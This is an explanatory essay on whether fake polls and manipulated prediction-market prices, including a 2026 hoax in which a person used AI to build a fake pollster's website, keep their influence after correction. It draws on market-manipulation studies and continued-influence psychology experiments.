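# Do short-lived AI distortions of polls, market odds and trending lists keep their influence after correction?

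## A fake pollster in August 2026, and what "surviving correction" means

An *authoritative signal* is a published number or ranking that people use as a summary of what many others know, want or do. Examples include opinion polls, betting odds, share prices and lists of trending songs. Donors, journalists, investors and voters act on these signals, often without being able to check them. A fake poll or planted news story can distort a signal, and generative AI, software that writes text or builds a website on request, has made such fakes cheap to produce. A fake's influence after it is exposed is a separate question from its initial influence, and few studies have followed an AI-made fake from its release to its exposure and beyond. A polling hoax in the summer of 2026 involved nearly every part of this problem.

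### The Median Strategies polls

In early August 2026 an unknown organisation called Median Strategies began posting election polls online. Its first social media message promised "no partisan clients, no campaign or party money". The firm was one person, a 21-year-old recent graduate named Rahil Prakash, who built the website with AI, according to Mediaite's *21-Year-Old Reveals Himself as Author of Widely Reported Fake Election Polls*. He published three polls and interviewed nobody. AAPOR (2026), the professional association of American survey researchers, said the responses were "simply made up".

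One poll put Francesca Hong, a democratic socialist, 23 points ahead of David Crowley in Wisconsin's Democratic primary for governor. Another gave Nevada's Republican governor, Joe Lombardo, a five-point lead in his re-election race. The last, on 13 August, put the mayor of Los Angeles, Karen Bass, nearly 12 points ahead of council member Nithya Raman in the 3 November runoff. It attributed the lead to people who had voted for Spencer Pratt, the reality-TV personality who finished third in June.

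The Los Angeles poll spread furthest. Its three-page release had one sentence on method, according to NOTUS's *Fake Poll Showing LA Mayor Karen Bass Leading Was a 'Social Experiment'*. Bass posted it as evidence that her campaign was "gaining momentum". The *California Post* and several local television and radio stations ran stories on it, as CalMatters, a non-profit newsroom, reported. Bass's spokesman later said that campaign leaders had read the polling memo and judged it genuine because several news outlets had covered it. Traugott, in *Reading the 2026 Polls*, suggests that newsrooms are open to unvetted polls because they want the latest figure on who is ahead, and local outlets seldom employ anyone who can vet a poll.

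Those who did vet the polls left them out. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026), an Associated Press article, found that none of the three polls appeared in the databases of *The New York Times*, Real Clear Politics or FiftyPlusOne, which collect polls and in some cases average them. The *Times* objected that the releases gave no basic information about how Median had run the polls or who was behind them. Mary Radcliffe, head of research at FiftyPlusOne, noticed that the Wisconsin release omitted the source of its voter file and the name of the company that had supplied part of the sample. She wrote to Median to ask about them and got no reply.

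The hoax ended when Noah Goldberg of the *Los Angeles Times* questioned Median about the Los Angeles poll. On Monday 17 August, Prakash, still anonymous, withdrew all three polls. A notice on the website described a "short-term social experiment" and asked people not to cite the figures. Bass deleted her post. *The Guardian* traced the website to Prakash and published his name that Thursday, with his apology to the Bass, Raman and Hong campaigns. It is unclear whether he would have confessed without the reporter's questions. The withdrawal came too late to make a difference in Wisconsin, where the primary had taken place the week before.

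### How a price becomes a probability

Part of the audience for the Los Angeles poll had money at stake. Kalshi and Polymarket are *prediction markets*, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. On 31 October 2024, days before the US presidential election, a contract on Donald Trump winning every swing state cost 26 cents (Fortune, 2024). It would pay $1 if he did and nothing if he did not. A trader who thought the chance was 35% would value the contract at 35 cents, so she would buy it and expect to gain 9 cents on average. If she thought the chance was 15%, she would sell, or buy the opposite contract for about 74 cents. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down until the money on the two sides balances, which is why people read 26 cents as a 26% chance.

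The reading is only approximate because a price weights opinions by the money behind them, so a few confident, wealthy people count for more than a crowd with small stakes. The problem is worst in a *thin market*, one with so few traders and orders that a small trade moves the price. There, a price of 65 cents may reflect little more than the last trader's opinion.

### What the markets did with the fake polls

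The Los Angeles market was thin. Peoples and colleagues report that a typical trade was under $10 in the days before the poll. Within fifteen minutes of Median's post, the price of a Kalshi contract on Bass rose from about 63 cents to about 65. On Polymarket, roughly twenty accounts traded thousands of contracts in her favour within six minutes of the campaign's post about the poll. At more than sixty cents a contract, those trades came to well over a thousand dollars. In Wisconsin and Nevada, the reporters found no discernible movement on either platform.

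Dayen, the executive editor of the magazine *The American Prospect*, followed the Los Angeles prices for longer. His starting figure differs from the Associated Press's by about a cent, which matters because the movement was so small.

| Price of a contract on Bass, in cents | Before the poll | Shortly after | Peak | After the withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi (Peoples and colleagues) | about 63 | about 65 | not given | not given |
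| Kalshi (Dayen) | 64.3 | 65.9 | 67.2 | lower, no figure given |
| Polymarket (Dayen) | 61 (the day before) | not given | 70 (17 August) | not given |

The last column matters most for judging what survives correction, and it is nearly empty. Dayen writes that the Kalshi price fell once the hoax came out, and that the Polymarket price had peaked early on 17 August, before the *Los Angeles Times* published. No account of the episode seems to give either market's price afterwards. So the best-documented case of an AI-assisted fake poll reaching a betting market has a decent record of the price rise but almost no record of how far prices fell back.

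Dayen suspects that the whole thing was a "pump-and-dump", a fraud in which a promoter buys an asset cheaply, spreads false good news about it and sells to people who believe the news. The evidence against Prakash is weak. People at or close to the companies told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that Kalshi found no bets on the three races in his account and that he does not appear to have a Polymarket account (Michigan Public, *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets*). This does not rule him out, because Polymarket's overseas site allows anonymous trading, but Dayen could not identify a large purchase followed by a sale either. In a pump-and-dump, the false price has to last only until the promoter has sold. If the price fully recovered an hour later, he would lose nothing, but the people who had bought from him would lose money because of the correction.

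### Why Wisconsin is a poor test

Kalshi's spokesman, Jack Such, told NPR that election markets are "a filter for misinformation" and had barely reacted to the fakes, but the lack of movement in Wisconsin doesn't show that traders recognised the fake poll there. Grigera Naón (2026) reported in *Prediction markets' reputation comes back to earth after surprise result in Wisconsin* that both platforms gave Hong about a 95% chance of winning, in line with conventional polls that pointed to an easy victory. A contract at 95 cents can rise by five cents at most, and a fake poll that agrees with the real ones gives traders no reason to buy, so the price would have stayed the same even if they had believed it.

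Crowley then won by less than half a percentage point. Some reports connected the two events, but genuine polls and the odds had already led people to expect Hong to win. Prakash's fake poll at most made some of them a little surer, and nobody measured that effect. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* correctly said that the fake reinforced a consensus that already cast Hong as the clear favourite. Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report* (2026) was less careful, describing the Median poll as viral and as feeding the false impression that Hong would be the nominee.

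A single upset cannot show that a 95% forecast was wrong. The proper test is whether, across many contracts at 95 cents, about 95 in every hundred pay out. Polymarket deleted a post that had boasted of Hong's 96% chance, while one of Kalshi's founders correctly told critics that "5% is not 0%". Grigera Naón lists two more misses from the preceding months: the markets gave Pratt about a 75% chance of reaching the Los Angeles runoff, and Kalshi gave the congressman Thomas Massie a similar chance of winning his primary in Kentucky. If all three prices had been right and the races independent, the chance of all three favourites losing would be 0.05 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.3%. But journalists picked these races out of a much larger number because the favourites lost, so the low figure is weaker evidence against the markets than it seems.

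Eddie Vale, a strategist on Crowley's campaign, made a more useful complaint when he told NPR that the markets were "just reacting belatedly to public information, like polls and news stories". If that is even partly true, a poll and a market price are not independent evidence about an election. A fake poll can shift the odds, and a journalist may then take the odds as confirmation of the poll.

### Distortion, correction and the share that remains

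A *distortion* is a movement of the signal caused by false content, fake participants or manipulative trades rather than by new facts. The rise in Bass's price after 13 August was probably at least partly a distortion. The Wisconsin price did not move, so it was not distorted, however many people saw the fake.

A *correction* is any public statement that the content or the signal was false, and a *retraction* is a correction made by the original source. Median's notice of 17 August was a retraction. The earlier decisions at the *Times* and FiftyPlusOne to leave the polls out were not corrections. They protected readers of those databases, but someone who had seen the Los Angeles poll on X could not learn from its absence there that it was false.

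The *retained share* is the part of the initial shift still present at a stated time after the distortion. Let $S_t$ be the signal at time $t$, let $B_t$ be the level it would have had at that time without the false content, and let time 0 be the moment of greatest distortion. Then

$$R_t = \frac{S_t - B_t}{S_0 - B_0}$$

The retained share is 0 if the correction or the market has undone the whole distortion, and 1 if neither has undone any of it. *Reversion*, the movement back towards the undistorted level, is 1 minus the retained share.

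Dayen's Kalshi figures put the price at 64.3 cents before the poll and 67.2 cents after it, an initial shift of 2.9 cents if the earlier price is taken as the undistorted level. If the price had settled at 65.3 cents after the withdrawal, the retained share of that shift would have been 1.0/2.9, or about a third; at 64.3 cents, it would have been zero. The record shows only that the price fell, so the retained share was below 1, but its exact value is unknown.

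Even a complete price record would not show the undistorted level $B$. Bass's chances could have changed between 13 and 17 August for reasons unrelated to the poll, so the price before the poll is only an estimate of where the price would have gone without it. That estimate is unreliable when the distortion is this small. Kalshi's price just before the poll and Polymarket's the day before already differed by about three cents, roughly the size of the entire shift on Kalshi. A retained share calculated from numbers like these would be mostly noise. Experiments avoid this problem by comparing people who saw the false content with similar people who did not. Much of the best evidence on correction therefore comes from experiments, though few of them involve AI-generated content.

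### Two clocks

How much a correction can achieve depends on when it comes. The *detection window* runs from the start of the distortion until someone establishes that it is false. The *harm window* is the period when the distortion can still change decisions.

In Los Angeles the detection window lasted about four days. The harm window for voters was far longer, since the runoff was still eleven weeks away when Median withdrew the poll, which left them ample time to hear of the retraction. Mark Baldassare, survey director at the Public Policy Institute of California, told CalMatters that the timing was a silver lining because few people follow politics in August, whereas in October voters have their ballots in hand. For traders the harm window was much shorter. Anyone who bought Bass at 67 cents because of the poll had made that mistake days before the correction. In Wisconsin the harm window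 closed on primary day, before anyone had exposed the fake. If the poll did keep any of Crowley's supporters at home or send donors elsewhere, a later correction could not undo that.

A second fake pollster, Wedgewood Polls, appeared in June 2026 and published surveys of closely watched contests until 20 October, when it admitted on X that nearly all its data was fake. *How a Fake Pollster May Have Hurt Real Candidates* (Greene, 2026) reports that the *Times* cited around 15 of its polls in that period. Unlike Prakash, the people behind Wedgewood answered questions. They told the *Times* about their methods, staff and funding, and they gave FiftyPlusOne two names, one of which belonged to a man with a confirmed history in the industry. In August, Radcliffe told the Associated Press that a faker might come up with plausible answers to her questions, which Wedgewood had already done in June.

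The firm was caught through its raw data. In *FiftyPlusOne just caught a pollster faking data*, Radcliffe, Morris and Burton (2026) describe how they followed up a tip by paying $900 for 600 interviews on Pollfish, the survey platform Wedgewood claimed to have used, and comparing the identification numbers in the two files. On the real platform, interviews that finish later get higher numbers. Wedgewood's numbers did not follow this pattern. Such a check takes money and expertise, and they ran this one only after getting a tip that included evidence. By then the detection window had lasted about four months.

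The correction came too late to help Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who was seeking the Democratic nomination for the US Senate. In late June, Wedgewood published a poll that had her in single digits. Greenwood (2026), in *'It's Misinformation'*, reports her account that her fundraising then "dried up", reporters began to call about her leaving the race, and she dropped out before the primary. The evidence that the poll caused this is her own testimony, and a campaign that was losing ground for other reasons would have lost donors too. But the sequence is plausible, and it shows the limits of the retained share as a measure. FiftyPlusOne has removed every Wedgewood survey from its averages, so the retained share there is now zero by construction, even though McMorrow is still out of the race.

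Wedgewood is evidence about fake polls in general, whatever tools its makers used. The Median case is more direct evidence about AI, though Prakash attributed only the website to AI.

### Where influence can remain

The McMorrow example shows why a single retained share is not enough. Influence can remain in several places and may fade at a different rate in each.

A distortion can persist in the signal itself, such as the price on Kalshi, the polling average or the position on a chart. This is the easiest kind to measure, and in a polling average it is also the easiest to repair, because an editor can delete the bad entries and recalculate. A distortion can also persist in people's judgement. Someone who read in the *California Post* that Pratt's voters were flocking to Bass may still think so after learning that the poll was fake, perhaps without remembering where the idea came from. The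 newspaper has since replaced the article, at the same web address, with one about Bass's demand for legal action, but readers who saw the original and never went back would not know.

A correction can prevent further trades, donations, votes and decisions to drop out, but it cannot undo those already made. It may even add to the damage to trust in polls, because it tells people that polls of this kind can be fiction. Campaigns & Elections' *Fake Surveys and Big Misses* found pollsters worried about their industry's credibility after Median. They were also worried about bad misses by genuine polls in Michigan and Wisconsin, so even if trust in polling did fall that summer, the hoax would be only one possible cause.

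AI can enter this chain at three points:

- **The source.** AI tools can supply the website, the release paperwork and even the tables of results for a pollster that does not exist, as Strength In Numbers (2026), a polling newsletter, warned after the Median affair.
- **The participants.** AI can fill in a genuine survey in place of real respondents, or run the accounts that make a song or a candidate look popular.
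- **The news around the signal.** AI can write the false report that traders react to, or a confident explanation of a price movement that had no real cause, including the short news items that sit beside the odds on betting pages.

None of this was impossible before AI. Research 2000 supplied the website Daily Kos with polls that the site denounced as fraudulent in 2010, and each came with a full press release, a methodology section and a sample questionnaire. AI has reduced the labour required. One graduate with an AI-built website got a fake into the news within days. People who read his Los Angeles poll reacted to a number and could not tell how he had made the page around it. That is the main reason to think that findings from older, hand-made fakes also apply to AI-made ones. They apply least well where AI changes the scale or speed of the deception, or where people distrust a signal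 because they know that AI can fake it.

### Four views

Writers disagree about which of these places holds the lasting damage. Those who trust markets expect little to survive, because anyone who knows better can profit by trading against a wrong price, which pushes it back. Such's remark about a filter is a short version of this view. Psychologists who study corrected information are less hopeful about people, because they find that a falsehood can keep shaping someone's judgement even after that person has read and accepted the correction. Others think the main harm comes from people acting before the correction arrives, as McMorrow says her donors did. Still others think the lasting effect is distrust, because once people know that someone can invent a poll, they discount the honest ones too, and a politician can dismiss a true but unwelcome number as another fake.

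The four views are partly compatible. Bass's price could have returned to where it was while a few readers kept a false idea of her strength, some traders lost money and a good many people thought worse of polls. The views conflict over how fast detection has to be. If traders correct prices by themselves, the four-day delay in Los Angeles did very little harm. If the harm lies in what people do because of the fake, exposing it after the vote does almost no good, and even exposing it before the vote may be too late for the donors. If false beliefs outlast their correction, speed helps mostly by reducing the number of people who ever see the fake. And if the lasting effect is distrust, a fast and very public exposure could do some of the damage itself.

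## The view that little survives, because others profit from undoing the distortion

Much of the economic research on prediction markets supports the view that traders soon undo a false price. In *Prediction Markets*, a survey of the early research, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004) wrote that the profit motive had usually been enough to defeat attempts at manipulation. In *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson called prediction market prices "especially incorruptible" and argued that rich manipulators would improve a market on climate change. The economist Michael Giberson agreed in Knowledge Problem's *Deep-pocketed Manipulators Are a Prediction Market's Friend*, reasoning that manipulators subsidise traders who bring real information.

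### How a false price attracts the trades that undo it

Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a mayor is re-elected costs 60 cents, and 60% is the best estimate of her chances. A supporter buys 10,000 contracts, steadily pushing the price up to 70 cents. He has paid about 65 cents each, or $6,500, for contracts worth $6,000 on average, so he expects to lose $500. Anyone who still thinks her chances are 60% can now sell at 70 cents and expect to gain 10 cents a contract, and their selling pushes the price back down. To hold it at 70 cents, the supporter has to buy every contract that others offer. Buying another 10,000 at that price would raise his expected loss to $1,500.

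Hanson's argument goes beyond recovery, because the manipulator's losses are other traders' gains and can fund new research. Research costs money, and if everyone in a market is well informed, nobody offers a bad price, so nobody earns much by finding out more. A wealthy manipulator who offers bad prices may make it profitable for a trader to commission a private poll, and her trades then bring what she learns into the price.

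On Kalshi, ordinary bettors rather than manipulators pay something like this subsidy. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett and O'Hara (2026) used 41.6 million trades to study market makers, who offer to buy or sell at posted prices and lose money when better-informed traders accept. Ordinary bettors buy too many "yes" contracts in markets that mostly end in "no", and their losses cover what the market makers lose to informed traders.

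### Hanson and Oprea's model

Hanson and Oprea (2009), in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy*, put the argument into a formal model, adapted from one that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. Kyle's basic version has an informed trader who knows the true value of an asset, noise traders who buy and sell for unrelated reasons, and a market maker who sees only the sum of their orders. The market maker sets the price at her best estimate of the value given that sum:

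$$p = \mu + \lambda(x + u), \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_v}{2\sigma_u}$$

Here $\mu$ is the expected value before trading, $x$ is the informed order, $u$ is the noise traders' order, and $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the value and of the noise. The informed trader's expected profit is $\sigma_v\sigma_u/2$, which rises with the noise because she can hide larger orders in a noisier market.

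Hanson and Oprea add a manipulator to a market model. He cares about the price itself, and his dissatisfaction grows with the square of its distance from his target. If the other traders knew his target exactly, they could work out his order and ignore it. If they know only the average target of such manipulators, they can allow for that average, and the rest of his order looks to them like noise. So the average target has no effect on prices. Greater uncertainty about the target makes informed trading more profitable, which can make prices more accurate on average.

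In a simplified example, a contract's value typically lies 10 cents from its expected value, and noise trading has a standard deviation of 1,000 contracts. An informed trader then expects to make $50. If the research costs $100, nobody does it, and the price stays at the expected value. If an unpredictable manipulator raises the combined noise to 3,000 contracts, the expected profit rises to $150 and somebody does the research. In Kyle's model, the resulting price removes half of the uncertainty about the value, measured as variance.

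A laboratory experiment supports this view. In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, Oprea, Porter and colleagues asked outsiders to forecast an asset's value from its market price alone, and gave some traders a stake in what the outsiders concluded. Those traders tried to push the price, but the outsiders' forecasts did not get worse.

As Hanson notes, the theorem says only that the prospect of manipulation improves prices on average, across all the manipulators who might turn up. In a particular case, a manipulator who wants to move the price more than other traders expected can still do so, because they may think he knows something. Traders are sometimes right to think that a large bettor is well informed. In 2024 a French investor's large bets on Trump raised the price on Polymarket, and commentators suspected an influence campaign. According to Free Systems' *When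 Predictions Become News*, by the political scientist Andrew Hall, the investor had commissioned private polls and seems to have just wanted to make money. Traders who sold to him because they thought he was a manipulator lost money.

The model also leaves out how long prices take to recover. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) present *How manipulable are prediction markets?* as the first study to trace the path of prices after a manipulation, and in their field experiment on the Manifold platform some of the effect was still visible after 60 days. Unlike the manipulator in the model, someone who fakes a poll need not bet at all. The reward for correcting the price then comes from traders who believed the poll, and it is only as large as the bets they placed.

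### What happened when people tried it

Most of the evidence on actual attempts at manipulation is older than generative AI, and nearly all of it concerns people who moved a price by trading or betting rather than by spreading a false report. It applies to AI-made fakes only by analogy.

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed bets of $500 and $1,000 on racehorses and then cancelled them, comparing each horse with a control horse at similar odds. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Camerer cancelled after about 12 minutes, and within about 20 the effect had gone. This was partly because racetrack odds depend on each horse's share of a common pool of money, so withdrawing a bet moves them back even if nobody reacts. The experiment shows that few bettors followed a false lead, but not that anyone made money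 by opposing it.

Election betting is a closer comparison. In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) collected 3,701 newspaper quotations of the odds in New York's election betting between 1880 and 1944, a market in which party operatives bet openly. In 1916 the sums wagered were more than twice what the campaigns spent. The newspapers carried 46 allegations of foul play, 19 of them of manipulation. The rest were of sham bets or bluffs, which made little difference to prices. In presidential races, alleged manipulation coincided with a jump of about 3.5 points, and the price was back in its earlier range by the second day, though it then began to rise again. Across all races, including those for governor and mayor, prices were still above their earlier range five days after alleged manipulation in the Democrats' favour. Half of the manipulation charges came within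 four days of the vote, so a distortion that lasted five days could last past the election. Rhode and Strumpf could not rule out that real news had moved the price.

Their experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, avoids that problem because one of them made the trades. On eleven evenings before the 2000 presidential election he bought contracts on one side or the other, choosing the side by a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index. He spent $3,116, about 2% of the market's total volume. The return on the contracts he bought jumped by 4% in the first half hour. The retained share of that jump was about 0.5 after two hours and zero after twelve.

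Some distortions took longer than average to disappear. Trades in the later half of the campaign moved the return by 8%, of which about half remained after five hours, a quarter after twelve, and none after a full day. This doesn't fit the theory well, because the market had grown by then and should have corrected itself faster. Rhode and Strumpf suspect that the newcomers were less experienced. Recovery also took about a day when the experimenter traded in two linked markets at once, as someone with inside information would. If other traders do give more credit to trades that seem informed, the effect of a well-made fake poll should last longer than that of a crude purchase. When the experimenter traded in only one of the two markets, the other barely moved, which suggests that few people mistook those trades for news.

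Rhode and Strumpf also examined two attacks on TradeSports, an online exchange, during the 2004 campaign. On 15 October the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in three minutes. Within five minutes of the attack's start, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level, and the attacker would have lost more than a tenth of the money by buying back at once. A smaller attack in September took about 45 minutes to wear off. Yet the October attack cost only about $20,000, and several newspapers covered it, including the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. If the aim was publicity, the attack succeeded even though the price recovered within minutes.

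The Free Democrats, a small German party, had the same aim in the Berlin state election of 1999. Hall reproduces an email in which party headquarters told members that a daily newspaper was printing prices from an election market, where the party stood at 4.23%, and asked them to buy. Headquarters explained that many citizens took the prices for "a result of opinion polls". Hansen, Schmidt and Strobel (2004) documented the episode in *Manipulation in political stock markets*, and later researchers have treated it as a case in which manipulation seems to have worked. It is hard to be sure that it did, because nobody knows how the price would have moved without the email. But party members who buy out of loyalty will do so despite an expected loss, and in a small market they can outnumber the people who would trade against them.

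In the best-known American case, someone placed a large order for Mitt Romney on InTrade, an online exchange, on the morning of 23 October 2012. His price rose from just under 41 cents to nearly 49, then quickly fell back. The press hardly noticed, and Hall knows of no confirmed identification of the buyer.

### Kalshi's nine seconds

Kalshi says its markets now correct even faster. It told NPR, in the Michigan Public report on the Median polls, that a trader had bet more than a million dollars on Spencer Pratt in a market on the Los Angeles primary and moved the odds for only nine seconds. Kalshi has an interest in this claim because it earns money from trading and was defending its election markets against calls to ban them. It does not appear to have published the study behind the claim, so it is unclear how far the odds moved, how Kalshi decided they had recovered, or whether the money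 arrived in one order or many.

The claim is plausible for a busy market. One December afternoon, Hall calculated from Kalshi's open orders that it would take a little over $30,000 to move JD Vance's price in the next presidential race from 30 to 33 cents, and he expected other traders to reverse the move at once. *Makers or Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) separately found, in more than 300,000 contracts, that Kalshi's prices are informative and become more accurate as a market approaches its close. But neither Hall's estimate nor this study tested whether prices recover from a million-dollar bet, and KQED's *What Can Prediction Markets Tell Us About the California Governor's Race?* included a warning that nobody yet knows how far one trader can move the listed odds.

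A price that recovers quickly can still be wrong. Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) reported that the markets' misplaced confidence in Pratt ran against the largest polls, which had him third. By Kalshi's own figures, his chance of advancing fell from 82% to 23% during the count. If the odds did return to their old level within nine seconds, none of the distortion remained, but that level was probably too high.

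### Where the argument applies

The argument holds only if there are enough traders for someone to notice the error and have the money to trade against it. Rhode and Strumpf list a large, thick market among the traits their cases shared. Hall, who discloses consulting income from a venture capital firm that has invested in Kalshi, still advises broadcasters not to report prices from thin markets such as the one on Ohio's 2028 Senate race, which would be cheap to move. Traders who oppose a manipulator can also run out of money. In laboratory experiments, Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, found that determined, well-funded manipulators could make prices uninformative and mislead people who relied on them.

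Traders also need information that does not come from the price. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) simulated a market in which a rich, biased trader could sustain a distortion when other traders partly copied the market price instead of relying on their own estimates. AI-written news could have a similar effect if several reports that look independent all derive from one fake. Traders also need time to act before the event, which they may lack when a fake appears on the eve of a vote.

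Finally, correcting the error must be profitable. The check that exposed Wedgewood cost $900 in survey fees. Bass contracts on Kalshi were overpriced by at most about three cents, so a trader who had spent as much to expose the Median poll would have needed to sell 30,000 of them at that price to cover the cost. The typical trade in that market was under $10. In a thin market, a small distortion can survive because removing it costs more than a trader could earn.

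An opinion poll does not meet this last condition at all, because nobody can trade against the published number. Someone who knew that Bass's 12-point lead was invented could bet against her, but the published lead would stay at 12 until Prakash withdrew it. Other polls supply independent information, so averaging them with a fake dilutes it. If nine honest polls show a lead of 5 points and a fake shows 12, the average is 5.7. The extra 0.7 stays until an editor removes the fake or it grows too old to count. Rival pollsters and reporters may enjoy exposing a fraud, but unlike a trader's reward, theirs does not grow with the size of the error.

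Outsiders have an even harder time correcting a trending list. A listener who knows that bots have inflated a song's plays cannot remove the false plays and can only avoid adding her own. People who see the song on the list and play it out of curiosity add real plays to the false ones. Only the platform can remove the false plays, and it would have to find them first.

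## The view that corrected information keeps shaping judgement

Traders can push a false price back to its old level, but people who saw it, or who read the fake poll behind it, still remember it. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how much such memories affect people who know the information was false. They use the term *continued influence effect* for people's reliance on information in later reasoning even after a credible correction. Most of the experiments use invented stories or accusations written by hand, and few use numbers. Extending the findings to AI-written falsehoods is probably a small step, because participants react to the text in front of them, but extending them to poll results is a larger one.

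### The warehouse fire

In 1988 the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow gave people a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, with a later report correcting an earlier one. Johnson and Seifert turned this into the field's standard test in *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994). Their earlier conference paper, *Memory and Discredited Information* (1992), describes one version of the test in detail.

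Sixty-four students at the University of Michigan read thirteen messages about the fire, one to a page, and could not turn back to earlier pages. For two of the three groups, the fifth message reported cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders in a closet. One of these groups learned in the next message that the closet had been empty, and the other learned this in the twelfth. A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. Other messages described oily smoke, explosions and toxic fumes.

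The students then summarised the reports, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and answered a questionnaire. Some questions tested their memory of the facts, and ten asked for inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions. A coder who did not know which group a student belonged to counted the answers consistent with paint and gas having been stored carelessly. The control group gave 1.3 such answers on average, the late-correction group 3.5 and the immediate-correction group 4.0. Everyone in the late-correction group and 91% of the immediate-correction group recalled the correction, and excluding those who forgot it did not change the pattern.

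The students who read the correction straight away did no better than the others, although they had almost no time to draw conclusions from the paint beforehand. They must have used the paint after the correction to make sense of the smoke and explosions, even though they could recall that it was not there. A failure to revise earlier conclusions therefore doesn't explain the result.

The effect is easy to overstate. In a follow-up with 61 students, Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, also asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Across all groups, only 13% of the students blamed the paint and gas, though about 65% mentioned them without qualification in their answers. The students used the false detail mainly as a convenient explanation for the oily smoke.

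### Why a correction may not be enough

Johnson and Seifert think that readers build a mental model of an event in which the parts help to explain one another. Removing a part, such as the paint, leaves a gap, and they think people prefer a complete account that is partly false to a true one that is incomplete. If they are right, a false detail that explains nothing should have little influence. To test this, some students in the 1993 experiment were told that a shop across the street sold paint and gas. Most of them remembered the shop, but they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that involved such materials. The average was 3.40 among students who read that there was paint in the closet and then read a correction, and 3.88 among those who never read a correction.

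The gap theory also implies that offering a replacement cause should make a correction more effective. In a second experiment, some students read that the closet was empty and that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags, which pointed to arson. These students gave far fewer answers involving paint and gas than students who read a plain denial.

Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994), in *The Implications of Corrections*, tested a different idea, that a correction works better when it explains how the mistake arose. Listeners normally assume that a speaker has a reason for what she says, so people who hear a claim and then its denial may wonder why anyone made the claim. Some of the 116 students read that the closet had held coffee and soda instead, or that a truckers' strike had stopped the delivery of the paint. Others read a more emphatic denial, that nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere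 on the premises.

The averages from the two papers give a retained share for each type of correction. The undistorted level is the average for students who never read about paint in the closet, which was 2.10 answers in Johnson and Seifert's second experiment and 0.70 in the study by Bush and colleagues. The full distortion is the average for students who read about the paint and saw no correction, which was 4.32 answers in the first study and 4.05 in the second.

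| Experiment | What the correction said | Answers using paint and gas | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and Seifert, 1993 | The closet was empty | 4.14 | 0.92 |
| Johnson and Seifert, 1993 | The closet was empty, and there were signs of arson | 2.60 | 0.23 |
| Bush and colleagues | The closet was empty | 2.16 | 0.44 |
| Bush and colleagues | There was never any paint or gas on the premises | 3.16 | 0.73 |
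| Bush and colleagues | The closet held coffee and soda | 1.85 | 0.34 |
| Bush and colleagues | The delivery never arrived | 1.74 | 0.31 |

Nearly identical plain denials left 0.92 of the distortion in one experiment and 0.44 in the other, so no single figure is very reliable. Each group had only about twenty students, and in the 1993 experiment the students who never read about the paint had read about arson instead, so they are an imperfect baseline for the plain denial. Corrections that included an explanation worked better in both studies, but none eliminated the influence. The emphatic denial seems to have worked less well than the plain one, perhaps because readers took the emphasis as a sign of doubt, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

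Other psychologists put more weight on memory. They think people store the claim and the correction separately, and that the claim comes to mind automatically while recalling the correction takes effort. The simplest version of this theory implies that the claim stops influencing people who remember both. Cohen, Halewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Continued influence of false accusations in forming impressions of political candidates*, tested this in two experiments with about 950 Americans, who read mock social media posts about fictional politicians. Some posts accused a candidate of misconduct, and the next post refuted the accusation. Participants rated these candidates lower than candidates who faced no accusation, even when they later recognised exactly which posts they had seen. The gap, divided by how much it varied between participants, was 0.56 and 0.50 in the two experiments right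 after reading. It fell to 0.27 in both within half an hour, and was still 0.27 two days later in the experiment that tested people again.

Forgetting may matter more over longer periods. Swire-Thompson (2022) found that belief in a false claim drifts back up after a correction, and that memory of the correction plays a large part in this. Familiarity could add to the drift, because people tend to think a statement more likely to be true if they have met it before, and they can still find it familiar after forgetting where they met it. On this account, influence should grow with time and repetition. The paint shop across the street was also familiar and had little effect, but those sessions lasted under an hour, which is too short to be a good test of a theory about forgetting.

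Thorson's *Belief Echoes* (2016) suggests that false information could keep influencing people even when they remember and accept the correction. In three experiments, damaging information about a politician kept shaping people's attitudes after they learned it was false, even if the correction came immediately. Her 2013 doctoral dissertation, also called *Belief Echoes*, describes two ways this can happen. In an affective echo, the accusation makes a stronger impression than its correction, so the bad feeling outlasts the belief. In a cognitive echo, a reader accepts that the claim was false but reasons that a politician who attracts such claims has probably done something else wrong. Affective echoes occurred among supporters of both parties, while cognitive echoes were more likely when the claim fitted what a person already thought.

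If Thorson is right, a correction should fix people's factual answers but not their ratings of the politician. The ratings that Cohen and colleagues collected fit this. But Cohen and colleagues also cite experiments with an invented person outside politics in which a retraction fully cancelled the effect of an accusation, and others in which people overcorrected.

### Is some of it reasonable?

Someone who still gives a retracted claim some weight may simply doubt the retraction. Madsen, Connor Desai and Pilditch (2019), in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation*, make this argument with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. In terms of odds it reads:

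$$\text{odds after both} = \text{prior odds} \times \frac{P(\text{report}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{report}\mid\text{false})} \times \frac{P(\text{retraction}\mid\text{true})}{P(\text{retraction}\mid\text{false})}$$

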